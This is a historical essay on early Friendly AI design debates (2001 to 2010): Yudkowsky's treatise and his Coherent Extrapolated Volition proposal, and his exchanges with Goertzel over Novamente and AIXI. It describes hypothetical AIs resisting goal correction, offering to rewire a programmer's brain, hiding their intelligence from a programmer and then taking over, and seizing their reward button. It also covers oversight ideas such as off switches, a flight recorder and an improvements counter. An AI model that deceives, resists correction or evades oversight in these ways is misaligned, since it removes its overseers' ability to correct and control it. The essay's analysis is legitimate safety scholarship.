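Smigrodzki eventually asked Leitl to decide whether the Friendly AI effort was a mortal danger or too incompetent to get started, since Leitl had been calling it both. Leitl admitted the discrepancy. He could not think of any current project that was a threat, but he wrote that the ideas were dangerous because they might inspire people with a better chance of succeeding. He considered arguing against the ideas a good use of his time.

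## How the Singularity Institute's designs allowed for their designer's mistakes, 2001 to 2004

Yudkowsky had assured den Otter and Leitl that a well-built AI would repair its makers' mistakes. He explained how in his 2001 treatise, *Creating Friendly AI*. In a 2004 essay on what such an AI should do with its power, he also considered appointing one person who could switch it off at the last moment.

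### Eight weeks of open commentary

The treatise began as a short supplement to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but after eight months it was twice as long as the rest of that paper. On 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001) offered an "open commentary" version to "the academic and futurist communities" in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. He asked readers to check an index of frequent questions before writing to him, since he might already have dealt with their point. The Foresight Institute carried a similar notice, gave mid-June as the tentative date for the official launch, and invited readers to discuss the paper at its gathering that weekend. In the treatise's version history, Yudkowsky wrote that the draft was circulating in the "transhumanist community", which is probably a more accurate description of its readers.

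Anyone who wanted to object to the treatise had a lot to read. In the preface to version 1.0, Yudkowsky recommended reading it straight through, and it now fills more than 270 pages. He opened the section that defines Friendliness by telling anyone who had skipped ahead to "forget it" and read the rest first. He had some reason for this, because people on the lists had been asking him the same questions for years. But a statistician who could have checked one of his probability arguments in an afternoon would have had to learn many new terms to find it.

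Version 1.0 came out on 15 June, eight weeks after the draft, and was about a fifth longer. The only entry in the version history that mentions anyone's suggestions is from 24 April, six days after the draft's release, and it records "some minor suggested bugfixes". The other entries list new material, rearranged sections and bugfixes of unstated origin. They are only a line or two long, so criticism may well have shaped the new material without being mentioned. But they don't show which serious objections Yudkowsky received, or why he rejected the ones he did. The opening pages include praise from Goertzel and from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer who chaired the Foresight Institute.

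After eight weeks, Yudkowsky called one of his main conclusions "still very tentative." He expected it to be more reliable after a year or two, once people were building research systems with it.

### A goal the AI can doubt

The first problem he had to solve was that an AI with fixed goals has a reason to resist correction. Suppose it has three supergoals, and a programmer wants to delete the third because it was a mistake. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it refuses the change, but only two if it agrees. The first outcome is better by its current goals, so it refuses.

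Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its supergoals as estimates of something outside itself, much as a scientist treats a measurement as an estimate of a real quantity. He called this "external reference semantics". The AI assumes that there is a right answer to the question of what is Friendly, that its current description of the answer may be wrong, and that its programmers know something about it. What they type is then evidence. He worked through the case of an AI that is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, by imagining 100,000 possible worlds:

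| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X is Friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Chance that X is Friendly, given what the programmer did | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

A statement from the programmer about whether X is unFriendly almost settles the question, even if the AI previously thought otherwise. If the programmer says nothing, the AI counts that slightly in favour of X, because the programmer would probably have spoken up if X were unFriendly.

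Doubt also gives the AI a motive to preserve its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI can raise that chance by learning more, so it should avoid anything that would cut it off from people who might correct it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because the AI might conclude that its real goal is whatever makes the programmer say "Friendly". In one of his imaginary dialogues, a programmer objects that this isn't what he meant, and the AI offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied. To avoid this, the AI has to understand why what a programmer says is evidence, which means looking at what caused him to say it.

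### Correcting a mistaken moral statement

Yudkowsky called the causes behind a moral judgement its "shapers". They include explicit principles, such as equality, and habits of thought that people rarely put into words, such as expecting a reason before they treat two people differently. He wanted the AI to learn these causes along with the judgements they produce, so that it could notice when a judgement did not follow from them.

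His scheme for correcting an error is abstract, but an example from elsewhere in the treatise can illustrate it. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer people to die, but they disagree about which side is safer. The scheme would apply if a Sinister programmed the traffic AI and the Sinisters were wrong.

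1. The programmer types that it is Friendly to send cars to the left. The AI has nothing else to go on, so it accepts this as very probably true.
2. The AI asks him why, or works it out from what it knows about people. It finds a wish to save lives and a belief that driving on the left causes fewer accidents.
3. Later it studies the accident records and finds that driving on the right is safer.
4. It keeps the wish, replaces the belief, and concludes that cars should go to the right.
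5. If the programmers have also taught it caution, it checks with them before it redirects the traffic.

An AI that had stored only the first statement could have read the same accident records without seeing that they mattered. The last step also matters. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an AI without enough caution has already transformed the Midwest by the time it accepts a correction to its goals and apologises.

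When a programmer cannot say why something seems wrong to him, Yudkowsky's design lets him mark the judgement as an "anchor", which tells the AI to look for causes he has not identified. If the programmer forbids something and gives a bad argument for the prohibition, the AI should suspect that he had a better reason and try to find it, rather than drop the prohibition as soon as the argument fails.

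The Sinister's mistake was easy to correct because it was factual. To correct mistakes about values, Yudkowsky relied on the rest of the programmer's outlook. Suppose the programmer tells the AI to give less weight to people whose surnames contain a certain letter. The AI can detect that this instruction conflicts with his habit of asking for a relevant difference between people before treating them differently. The rest of his beliefs support that habit more than they support the instruction.

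This fails if the programmer's whole outlook is skewed, so Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to discount whatever was peculiar to the programmer. He divided a person into what nearly all humans share, abilities that vary by degree, and a personal layer of beliefs and ideas, and thought the finished AI's morality should rest on the first two. He argued that if everyone's wishes could be added together, selfish wishes would mostly cancel, because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic wishes would add up like the light in a laser.

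Yudkowsky thought that two different programmers who both wanted this result would "quite probably" end up with identical AIs. Two separate teams could in principle test this prediction. But they would need two working AIs, and since both teams would be using his design, the AIs might match because the teams had copied the same error. Averaging has a similar weakness, because it removes the mistakes on which people differ but not the ones they all share.

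The most ambitious part of the design extends the same treatment to the AI's own code. Yudkowsky compared the AI to someone who types "friendly", sees "frqendly" on the screen, and corrects it because he knows what he meant to write. The AI would regard its code as the result of what its programmers intended, and repair any errors that had come between the intention and the code. He called this "causal validity semantics". The AI could even apply it to causal validity semantics itself. If the programmers decided that they should never have included it, the AI would ideally understand why and rewrite itself without it.

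### Who checks the machinery?

The AI trusts its programmers' statements because the programmers have told it that their statements are reliable. Yudkowsky called this circularity "irreducible and real", though not fatal. A circular assurance does no harm if it is true, and the AI can lower its trust when it finds that the programmers were wrong. If they claim 99% confidence in a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be correct, it can treat their 99% as 95%. This adjustment works well for matters the AI can check for itself, such as accident records, but it has no such records for moral statements and must judge them with methods that came from the same people.

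Yudkowsky argued that an AI could use its programmers' methods of finding errors to catch the programmers' own errors, provided that their thinking about morality and about error correction was "more or less independent". Suppose a designer gets one moral statement in ten badly wrong, and his error-checking misses one mistake in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one statement in a hundred will be badly wrong and go uncorrected. If the same blind spot causes both, as many as one in ten may be. Yudkowsky had worked out both the moral theory and the machinery for correcting it, so there was good reason to worry about a shared blind spot.

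Yudkowsky came close to this point in a footnote. He imagined an AI that discovers its programmers have been lying to it. He suggested that if the Singularity Institute had nothing to do with the project, the AI could still consult *Creating Friendly AI*, because errors in the treatise would be fairly independent of errors in the AI's own programming. This is sensible advice for an AI built by someone else, but the treatise would not give the Institute's own AI an independent check.

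Yudkowsky acknowledged a weakness in the foundations of causal validity semantics. It relies on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause, but the chain of causes goes back to a time when there were only chemicals, so the rule has no obvious starting point. He offered a way around this and added, "I confess that I'm still slightly shaky on this part". He took comfort in the thought that the AI could correct his choice, but it would be making the correction with the machinery he was unsure about. Goertzel instead doubted whether an AI's goals would stay the same at all while it rewrote itself.

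Testing might have caught such faults, but Yudkowsky expected the moral part of the design to need high intelligence. A young AI's attempts at philosophy might be useless, or right only by luck, and he warned that they might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. In that case, nobody could find out beforehand whether the AI would correct its makers' mistakes properly.

He therefore added some brakes and tests:

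- An "improvements counter" would keep track of the changes the AI made to itself. If it normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving and call the programmers after 50,000 that nobody had approved. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down.
- In a "wisdom tournament", the AI would work out what it would have done if it had been stupider, biased or misinformed, and whether it would still have behaved well.
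- A "flight recorder" would store everything needed to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment, in a form that neither the AI nor the people working on it could alter.

The recorder would have been very useful to an outside examiner, who would not have had to take the project's word for what had happened. Yudkowsky thought it would mainly relieve anxiety, at great expense, and he doubted that the Institute could afford one at the start. The counter was cheap, and he recommended it for every self-improving program. But it would summon the project's own programmers, who would be looking for faults in a theory they had already accepted.

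### One expert and a quiet launch

In 2001 the Institute's only available expert on Friendliness was Yudkowsky, who also expected to lead the research when coding began. He hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" who would stay off the Institute's development team but see all its results. The position resembled an internal auditor's, but its purpose was to help other AI projects with their designs, and Yudkowsky gave it no authority over the Institute's own. He opposed both regulation and a review board of eminent scientists, because he preferred to trust that the ablest researchers would be running the leading projects.

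In his earlier strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had wanted strangers to read the core code because they would test it, debug it and think of better designs. "We'll need all the intelligence we can get", he wrote. When he later decided on a private team, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might let him build one with fewer resources. He did not mention safety in that explanation, but the change meant that outsiders would have only his papers to criticise.

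The plan also called for some discretion about the launch. Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest path to the Singularity would include no interference from politicians, and supercomputer vendors who would "either believe or turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the final program. The owner of the hardware is one of the few outsiders who can stop a private project, so he was in effect hoping that a possible check would not be used. He had also given up the idea of running the program across the Internet, mainly because doing so would attract regulation or protest. But he did not try to hide his ideas. He saw no point in toning down his more advanced web pages, since he expected opponents to accuse the Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever the pages said.

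In the treatise, Yudkowsky considered what a project should do if it found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff. Unless society had grown used to the idea of a Singularity, he wanted the project to telephone the Institute's Evangelist, who should tell nobody else, "including me", because he thought the news might start a worldwide panic. He was consistent in excluding himself, but the plan would leave the decision to the project and one adviser when a second opinion would be most useful. Hibbard, in *SIAI CV critique*, doubted that a small group could keep real AI to itself, because he expected the US government to take it over.

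### The Last Judge

In 2004 Yudkowsky changed his account of what a Friendly AI should do, and at first called the new proposal "Collective Volition". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In another sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want, in this second sense, if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and to act where their wishes agreed. The AI might also replace itself with something else if that turned out to be what people wanted.

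The proposal allows for mistakes by the designer. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. He wrote that they didn't have to get the process exactly right the first time, as long as it worked well enough to find a better one. If a young AI found human wishes too confused to extrapolate, it should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

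But the process might work as designed and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky's own example was that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not write a list of rights into the AI to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three of every ten rights wrong, and because choosing them would amount to taking over the world.

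The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, somebody "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", to look at the extrapolated outcome before the AI took irrevocable control. The judge could answer only yes or no, and could not strike out the vote against the minority and keep the rest, or ask for a different future. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". The programmers could also refuse to go on, or take a vote among themselves.

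If the judge refused an outcome, the programmers might try another way of extrapolating. Yudkowsky allowed about three attempts, so that they could not keep trying until they got a future they liked. Such a limit also reduces the chance of a terrible outcome being approved by mistake. If a judge wrongly approves one terrible outcome in ten, and the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one of three is about 27%.

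He also worried about wrongful refusals. Somebody from 1800 who saw America in 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and even most abolitionists might wonder whether ending slavery had been wise. A judge from our time could reject a good future for equally bad reasons. This is a serious objection to letting anyone veto an outcome, but it has much less force against a review of the design, because a person can find a mistake in a probability calculation without approving of the future the AI might produce.

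The two kinds of examination would catch different faults. A reviewer of the design reads the theory and the code while the AI is still weak, and can tell the programmers which assumption is wrong. The judge would see a result and could only tell them yes or no, but could recognise a horrifying future without knowing which line of code had led to it. However, the judge would presumably have to rely on the AI for the preview, because nobody else could compute it.

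Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was to make a self-improving machine pursue the intended goal at all. Programmers might train an AI to make people smile, he wrote, and it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI like that would have no reason to wait for a judge, or to show the judge an honest preview. The judge could therefore guard against a bad answer only if the machine was otherwise working properly, and somebody would first have to establish that by other means. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, the proposal is only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

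A message posted to SL4, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, raised another difficulty. Its writer supposed that the extrapolation could settle into any of several quite different futures. The Last Judge could only answer yes or no, so it could not choose among them, and the writer asked whether it would then call the whole thing off.

The Last Judge was always a tentative part of the plan. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory of Friendly AI would probably determine how to verify the AI, including whether to have a judge, and that a judge would be hard to set up safely. He thought the subject deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write. His general rule in the meantime was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. By this rule, the programmers should not launch an AI until it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an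 AI worked, and they would have to decide when it had reached that standard. Elsewhere in the essay he told programmers never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto", but he did not advise giving one to human colleagues outside the project.

Yudkowsky did try to imagine an outsider's objections. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future, and he resolved to follow that advice. He would not want them to trust their present opinions, so he should not trust his own. The exercise is a good one, and it exposes a designer who simply writes in his own morality. But Yudkowsky had to imagine the terrorists' replies himself, and a real opponent might have said something he hadn't thought of.

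### Objections, free and paid

When the essay appeared in June 2004, the Foresight Institute printed a notice in which Yudkowsky joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was "okay with this". By the reasoning in his own treatise, silence is evidence only when people are paying attention and would speak up, and very few people had heard of the essay.

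Yudkowsky answered objections from some of the people who had heard of collective volition. When Michael Roy Ames complained on SL4 that it was confusing to describe a collective volition as *doing* something, Yudkowsky agreed that his wording was confusing but said the concept was too. He also published a long exchange with Christian Rovner, who disliked the idea that a majority might coerce a minority. Yudkowsky conceded that if Rovner's libertarianism was correct, his own design was wrong. He kept the design because, he argued, a collective process could later choose to leave individuals alone, but an individual process could never become collective.

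Yudkowsky also announced an experimental rule for SL4. Anyone who wanted to argue about what the extrapolation would produce had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He feared that people would enjoy the speculation so much that they would never do any technical work. Pointing out a problem was free, but he warned that he would bill anybody who presented speculation as a problem. The designer therefore decided which objections counted as problems. A member who thought the outcome would be dreadful might have had to donate before saying so, even though a Last Judge would have to examine the same question.

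## Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky examine each other's designs, 2000 to 2010

Ben Goertzel was better placed than most people on the lists to find faults in Yudkowsky's design, because he was trying to build his own general AI. From 2000 on, the two read each other's documents and objected to them in public. This was the closest the lists came to technical peer review, but there was no editor, as there is at a scientific journal, to pick the reviewers and reject papers. Each reviewer was also a competitor, and each author decided for himself what to do about the objections.

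### Objections to an unfinished theory

Yudkowsky told the Extropians that, by October 2000, Goertzel had read version 2.2 of *Coding a Transhuman AI* and the two had begun trading comments on SL4. Yudkowsky had yet to read Webmind's newly released design documents or publish the part of his paper that dealt with Friendliness.

In January 2001, Goertzel conceded much to Yudkowsky in his web journal, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel 2001). He expected AIs to be much saner than people, because they would not have evolved among predators or fought for mates, and they could examine their own minds and remove whatever they disliked. But he doubted that they would stay friendly. Most humans find other humans more interesting than computers, and he thought most AIs would likewise come to prefer one another's company. Friendliness to humans might end up "number 5,347 on their priority list".

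Goertzel also expected a kind of evolution among AIs, since computing power is finite and programs can copy themselves. He had experimented with genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem by copying, varying and selecting them, and had found that the starting point made little difference to where a population ended up. He therefore thought Friendly AIs might evolve into indifferent ones, however carefully people had made the first. Yudkowsky answered that evolution needs imperfect copies, and asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all, or let the part that made it Friendly change in the copies. Goertzel replied that an AI unable to predict the effect of a change might try it out on a clone. He thought the first AIs able to copy themselves would take care to keep their offspring Friendly, but doubted that this would still be true of "the 99'th generation".

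Genetic algorithms are a weak guide here because a Friendly AI, unlike the programs in them, would choose its own offspring. An AI that tries a change on a clone can also discard the clone if it turns out less Friendly. But the AI has to be able to tell that the clone is less Friendly, and a year later Goertzel's main objection was that it might not be able to.

### Novamente's node for Friendliness

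Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to write something about the goal system of Novamente, the project that followed Webmind. Goertzel found it hard to explain that part separately from the rest. On 8 March 2002, he sent SL4 a message titled *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), containing a rough section he had just typed for a book about the project.

Novamente stored what it knew as a network of nodes joined by links, and its goals were nodes too. One of them, MaximizeFriendliness, was by Goertzel's account very close to what Yudkowsky meant by Friendliness. But Novamente had no built-in supergoal, so Goertzel proposed to raise the node's influence in two ways:

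1. The system would constantly pump "activation" to the node, which roughly means keeping that goal at the front of its attention.
2. The system would favour new links that marked other goals as subgoals of MaximizeFriendliness. If the goal of curing a disease acquired such a link, for example, Novamente would pursue the cure as a way of being Friendly.

With enough of these links, the network would come to resemble Yudkowsky's hierarchy. Goertzel thought that suitable parameter settings would bring this about. But while a reviewer of Yudkowsky's design can look for Friendliness at the top of the goal system, a reviewer of Novamente would have to measure how much the node influenced the system's behaviour, and measure it again whenever the settings or the links changed.

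Novamente also had a PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in the brain. Goertzel (2002) described it two months later in an essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*. The system's simplest goal was to keep this node satisfied. The node's satisfaction rose when the system created new patterns, knew a wide variety of them, or preserved old ones that had been useful. Goertzel could define these conditions mathematically, but he could not define human happiness that way, and Novamente had no senses to recognise it. He planned to let the system's teachers raise its pleasure directly when it was with happy people, until it learned to value their happiness.

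He put off work on cameras and microphones for at least a couple of years because he had harder problems to solve. He admitted that an AI without some ability like sight or hearing might become superhumanly intelligent and never learn to tell whether a person was happy.

### How a small error could grow

Goertzel's main objection in the March message applied to Novamente as much as to Yudkowsky's design. An AI that rewrites itself to stay Friendly might make itself slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then use that damaged judgement to plan its next revision. Goertzel thought such a mistake was almost inevitable sooner or later, and he asked how likely these mistakes were to lead the AI further and further from Friendliness.

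Neither man put numbers on this, but invented ones show why it matters. Suppose each revision preserves 99.9% of the AI's ability to judge Friendliness. After *n* revisions, 0.999 to the power *n* of that ability remains. The last column assumes that the AI repairs nine-tenths of each loss.

| Revisions | Left without repairs | Left with repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
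| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |

The repairs make the decline ten times slower, but stopping it would require a fixed standard for the AI to return to. The errors might also partly cancel out. If each one moved the AI's idea of Friendliness by 0.1% in one of two directions at random, the idea would typically be only about 3% from its starting point after 1,000 revisions. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the AI repairs itself and whether its errors tend to push in the same direction, and Goertzel did not claim to know either.

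The risk of compounding error also depends on what the AI is revising. In February 2002, Goertzel had distinguished a mind like the human brain, which learns while its basic mechanisms stay fixed, from one that could rebuild itself out of different parts. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different processes and warned against predicting the second from the first. A mind that only learns may change thousands of beliefs while still using the same mechanisms to judge them, so compounding error is a worry mainly for a mind that rebuilds those mechanisms.

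Yudkowsky's treatise already contained a partial answer. His AI was supposed to treat its idea of Friendliness as an estimate and keep consulting its programmers, who would serve as the fixed standard. This should work as long as the programmers can follow what the AI is doing, but in a hard takeoff the AI might revise itself thousands of times between conversations with them.

Goertzel also raised the possibility that the AI's notion of Friendliness would slowly drift even if the AI made no errors. A designer might try to prevent this by giving the AI a second goal, never to let that notion change substantially. Goertzel thought this would be extremely hard to ensure, because a concept in Novamente got its meaning from its links to a huge number of others. The node for Friendliness could look exactly the same after a revision even if the system's concepts of harm and consent had changed.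 A superhuman AI might invent a way to keep the meaning fixed, but perhaps only after it had already drifted.

As a tentative remedy, Goertzel suggested that Novamente should live among Friendly humans who would keep reinforcing its idea of Friendliness, since people who talk to one another a lot tend to keep the same definitions of things. This requires a slow takeoff and an AI that still cares what people think, although a year earlier he had predicted that AIs would lose interest in people. By May 2003, he thought the disagreement over whether takeoff would be hard or soft was the key to the whole debate.

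Yudkowsky later set a much stricter standard. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a Friendly AI should guarantee every change that might affect its values, by methods strong enough to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". For an AI to have a 99% chance of making a billion independent changes without a harmful one, the risk from each must be about one in a hundred billion. Nobody could run enough trials to establish such a figure by watching the AI. A guarantee of this kind would keep small errors from compounding, but Yudkowsky was describing a requirement that no known method yet met.

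### Which values would last

In *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel asked which values were most likely to survive repeated self-modification. He believed that minds tend to organise themselves as a "dual network", in which more abstract concepts sit above more concrete ones and have more control. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, but the rules they derive from this value, such as those on capital punishment, vary between cultures.

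Yudkowsky had placed something fairly concrete, being good to humans, at the top of an AI's hierarchy of values, with more general values underneath. Goertzel thought that self-modification was virtually certain to overturn this order. He would put general values at the top, such as the creation of new patterns, and teach kindness to humans as something that followed from them. He expected an AI to settle into the same arrangement as it rewrote itself. But he acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky were comparing intuitions. Yudkowsky apparently thought the risk of losing Friendliness was fairly low, Goertzel thought it was extremely high, and nobody had a theory that could settle the matter.

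Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*. He had read through the Novamente manuscript by then and thought he could see where Goertzel's intuition came from, but he believed it confused two structures. The first is the hierarchy of categories, in which a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. The second is the causal order of events, and goals depend on this one. An ultimate goal therefore does not have to be more abstract than the means of reaching it. A mother may study statistics, which is abstract, because she wants her son to recover from an illness, which is concrete.

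He added that people mostly aim at things of middling generality, which psychologists call basic-level categories, such as "chair". Anyone can picture a chair and knows how to sit on it, whereas "furniture" is too general to picture. Yudkowsky thought much of Friendliness consisted of such categories, or would come to for the AI. Even if it didn't, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping it stable, as long as the AI got feedback, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button, and its abstract ideas stayed connected to concrete ones.

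The distinction is a good one, and it removes much of Goertzel's reason for expecting an upheaval. It does not answer the argument about compounding errors, since a concrete goal can go wrong in small steps as easily as an abstract one. The button does not help much either, because an AI might mistake its programmers' approval for the goal itself, as Yudkowsky had warned in his own treatise. Goertzel's scheme is flawed in a different way, because an AI could forever keep the goal of creating new patterns and have no use for people. He gave his values about life and happiness only "a prayer of survival", and only if someone embedded them in a well-built hierarchy.

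### Language or code first?

In June 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about how an AI would learn from people. Goertzel thought it would absorb human ways of thinking by solving problems alongside its teachers, even if they could not state what they were teaching. Yudkowsky asked which algorithm would extract these ways of thinking from the record of a conversation. If Goertzel did not know in advance how it would work, Yudkowsky wrote, "I predict that nothing will happen."

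Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed understanding of how it could work. Mathematicians learn which proof strategies tend to work by reading proofs, because textbooks rarely spell the strategies out, and programmers learn in much the same way. Novamente would do this with its general mechanism for learning procedures, given the right parameter settings. Goertzel had named the component that would do the job but had not explained why it would succeed, so Yudkowsky's question was fair. However, Yudkowsky's prediction was too strong as a general rule. Large language models have since learned to write prose and programs from enormous numbers of examples, without their builders knowing in advance what the models would learn.

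They also disagreed about whether an AI would first master human language or its own source code. Yudkowsky expected code, since an AI could experiment with programs quickly and would not need to know about the outside world to understand them. Goertzel expected language, because programming takes complicated chains of reasoning that most people never learn, whereas most of the thinking behind ordinary speech is simple.

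If the AI learns language first, people can explain what they mean by Friendliness before it can rewrite itself drastically. An AI that learns code first may begin a takeoff before anyone can explain anything to it. Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that Yudkowsky's approach would leave a smaller gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence, and so less room for correction. But Goertzel thought it was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future.

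### AIXI and the failure that gives no warning

Such arguments can go on for years, because a designer can always say that the finished system will have a feature that answers the objection. On a separate mailing list for people working on general AI, Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

Yudkowsky first summed up Goertzel's position as being that an informal theory of AI morality was good enough to begin with, because programmers would learn the rest by raising a young AI. Goertzel called this almost a good summary but said that it understated his uncertainty, since they might find as the work progressed that they needed a systematic theory to go on safely. Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to find out whether he needed the theory, and that some mistakes can't be recognized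 from experience until it is too late.

For example, suppose a programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and that an AI's intelligence can grow only at a steady rate. He builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak and gets most of its information from him, cooperating serves its interests, so it cooperates, as his theory predicts. Eventually it realises that he is wrong on both points. His lessons about cooperation have also taught it what deception is. It lets him think that it is about as intelligent as Einstein, and offers to design a new antibiotic if he will let it experiment with proteins. Everything he sees confirms his theory until a year later, when the AI turns the solar system into computers.

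AIXI made it possible to study a failure like this without arguing about anyone's unfinished software. It is an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can. It considers every program that could be producing its observations so far, and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2 to the power −*n*, so simpler explanations count for more. If only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12, the shorter one has four times the weight, and AIXI treats it as 80% likely. AIXI works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each program, averages the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best course. No real computer could run AIXI, because the number of programs is unlimited, but its definition is complete, so anyone can work out what it would do.

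Suppose AIXI's operators try to make it moral by pressing a reward button whenever it behaves well. It will behave well as long as that is the best way to get the reward. Yudkowsky (2005) wrote in *Technical definitions of FAI* that, even if everything worked exactly as Hutter had specified, AIXI with more power would rearrange as much of the future as it could reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

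Someone defending a real project could answer that his system would have grown fond of people by then, but he cannot say this about AIXI, because nothing in its definition would make it fond of anyone. If a critic derives a disaster from the definition, the defender has to find a mistake in the derivation. Yudkowsky complained that when he tried to explain to Bill Hibbard why rewards alone were not enough, Hibbard told him he was forgetting another algorithm.

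Yudkowsky asked Goertzel whether he would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not spotted this. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

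Goertzel did not take the test. He had not thought very hard about AIXI, he was answering between other tasks, and he had to leave for a funding meeting in half an hour. He wrote that what he noticed in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his whole team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky answered that tired and overworked researchers still face the consequences of their mistakes.

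Goertzel had a reasonable excuse for not solving a puzzle before a meeting, but AIXI was closer to his own project than he acknowledged. Novamente's teachers were going to train it by raising its pleasure, which is much like pressing AIXI's button. He should have explained what would stop a highly intelligent Novamente from taking control of its own pleasure. But passing the test would not have shown that Novamente was safe, because a complicated system can have faults that a simple model lacks.

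Goertzel also objected that nothing in Yudkowsky's published writings showed that a moral AI had no significant chance of coming about by accident, as Yudkowsky maintained. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that the conclusion came from unpublished theory that would take a book to explain. He thought people could still give it some weight, because it may be rational to trust an expert on claims they can't check if the claims they can check hold up. As an example of a checkable claim, he cited a problem he had devised to defeat a restricted version of AIXI. The theory behind it involved something he called "Golden correlations", which he had explained to only two other people.

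This is roughly how most of us treat physicists, but physicists check one another's work, and nobody could check a theory that Yudkowsky had not written down. He could also be right about AIXI and wrong about how hard it is to make an AI moral. Readers of the list could have said much the same about him as he said about experts on international politics. He wrote that he did not understand the subject and did not trust the experts to tell the truth about it, so he ended up not knowing whom to believe.

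### Who would decide that Novamente was ready?

In December 2004, Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research - Help Wanted*, listed the main complaints about Novamente from readers of the book's early drafts who believed that some design for general AI could work. Some thought Novamente was too complicated, had too much built in, or needed a better learning algorithm. Others thought logic should emerge from simpler processes instead of explicit rules. Goertzel had an answer to each complaint. None of the complaints he listed concerned safety. Competent readers who are judging whether a design will work may never consider the consequences if it does, so a safety review has to ask them about those consequences directly.

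In February of that year, Goertzel had considered what should happen if such a machine did work. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004), he used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow. He wanted researchers to study AI below human level as quickly and carefully as they could, present their findings to the public, and educate as many people as possible about the choice ahead. If self-improving AI then looked too dangerous, he thought they should build a "Singularity Steward" to keep the world stable. If the danger looked acceptable compared with the alternatives, they should build self-improving AI as fast as possible.

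The Steward would be somewhat more intelligent than people but have no drive to improve itself, and it would depend on humans for its survival. It would use mass surveillance, and perhaps brain scans, to prevent anyone from developing dangerous technology. It would study the next steps very slowly with selected scientists. Its hard-wired code would allow a move toward the Transcension only if both the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed.

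That would give the public a real veto, but someone would have to build the Steward first and write the rule correctly. Goertzel thought some power bloc would most likely build it to serve its own interests. He hoped instead for more rational politics, or for a fairly small group with good intentions, such as an international team of scientists. His plan did not assign anyone to inspect that group's work.

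Goertzel was "not in favor of a single human being or tiny research team" choosing the ethical principle that would guide the AI. He wanted a broad group of people to choose it, but he was not sure that Hibbard was right to prefer a democratic process, and he left the details for another essay. He did not think anyone could honestly guarantee people that they could go on living as before, so he proposed to persuade the majority that the risk was worth taking. He rejected both lying to them and launching the AI against their will. But he did not say who would judge whether the risk was acceptable, or whether whoever judged it could stop Novamente if its builders disagreed.

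Goertzel's favourite principle, that the AI should maximise happiness, growth and choice, shows why outsiders might have wanted a say. He added choice because he thought an AI pursuing only happiness and growth would be unlikely to keep the human race. But choice was only one of three values. When two beings' choices conflicted, the AI would favour the one that led to more happiness and growth in the universe, even if the other was a human's. A Novamente that worked perfectly could therefore still do something most people would want to prevent.

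### From "we all die" to "mostly harmless"

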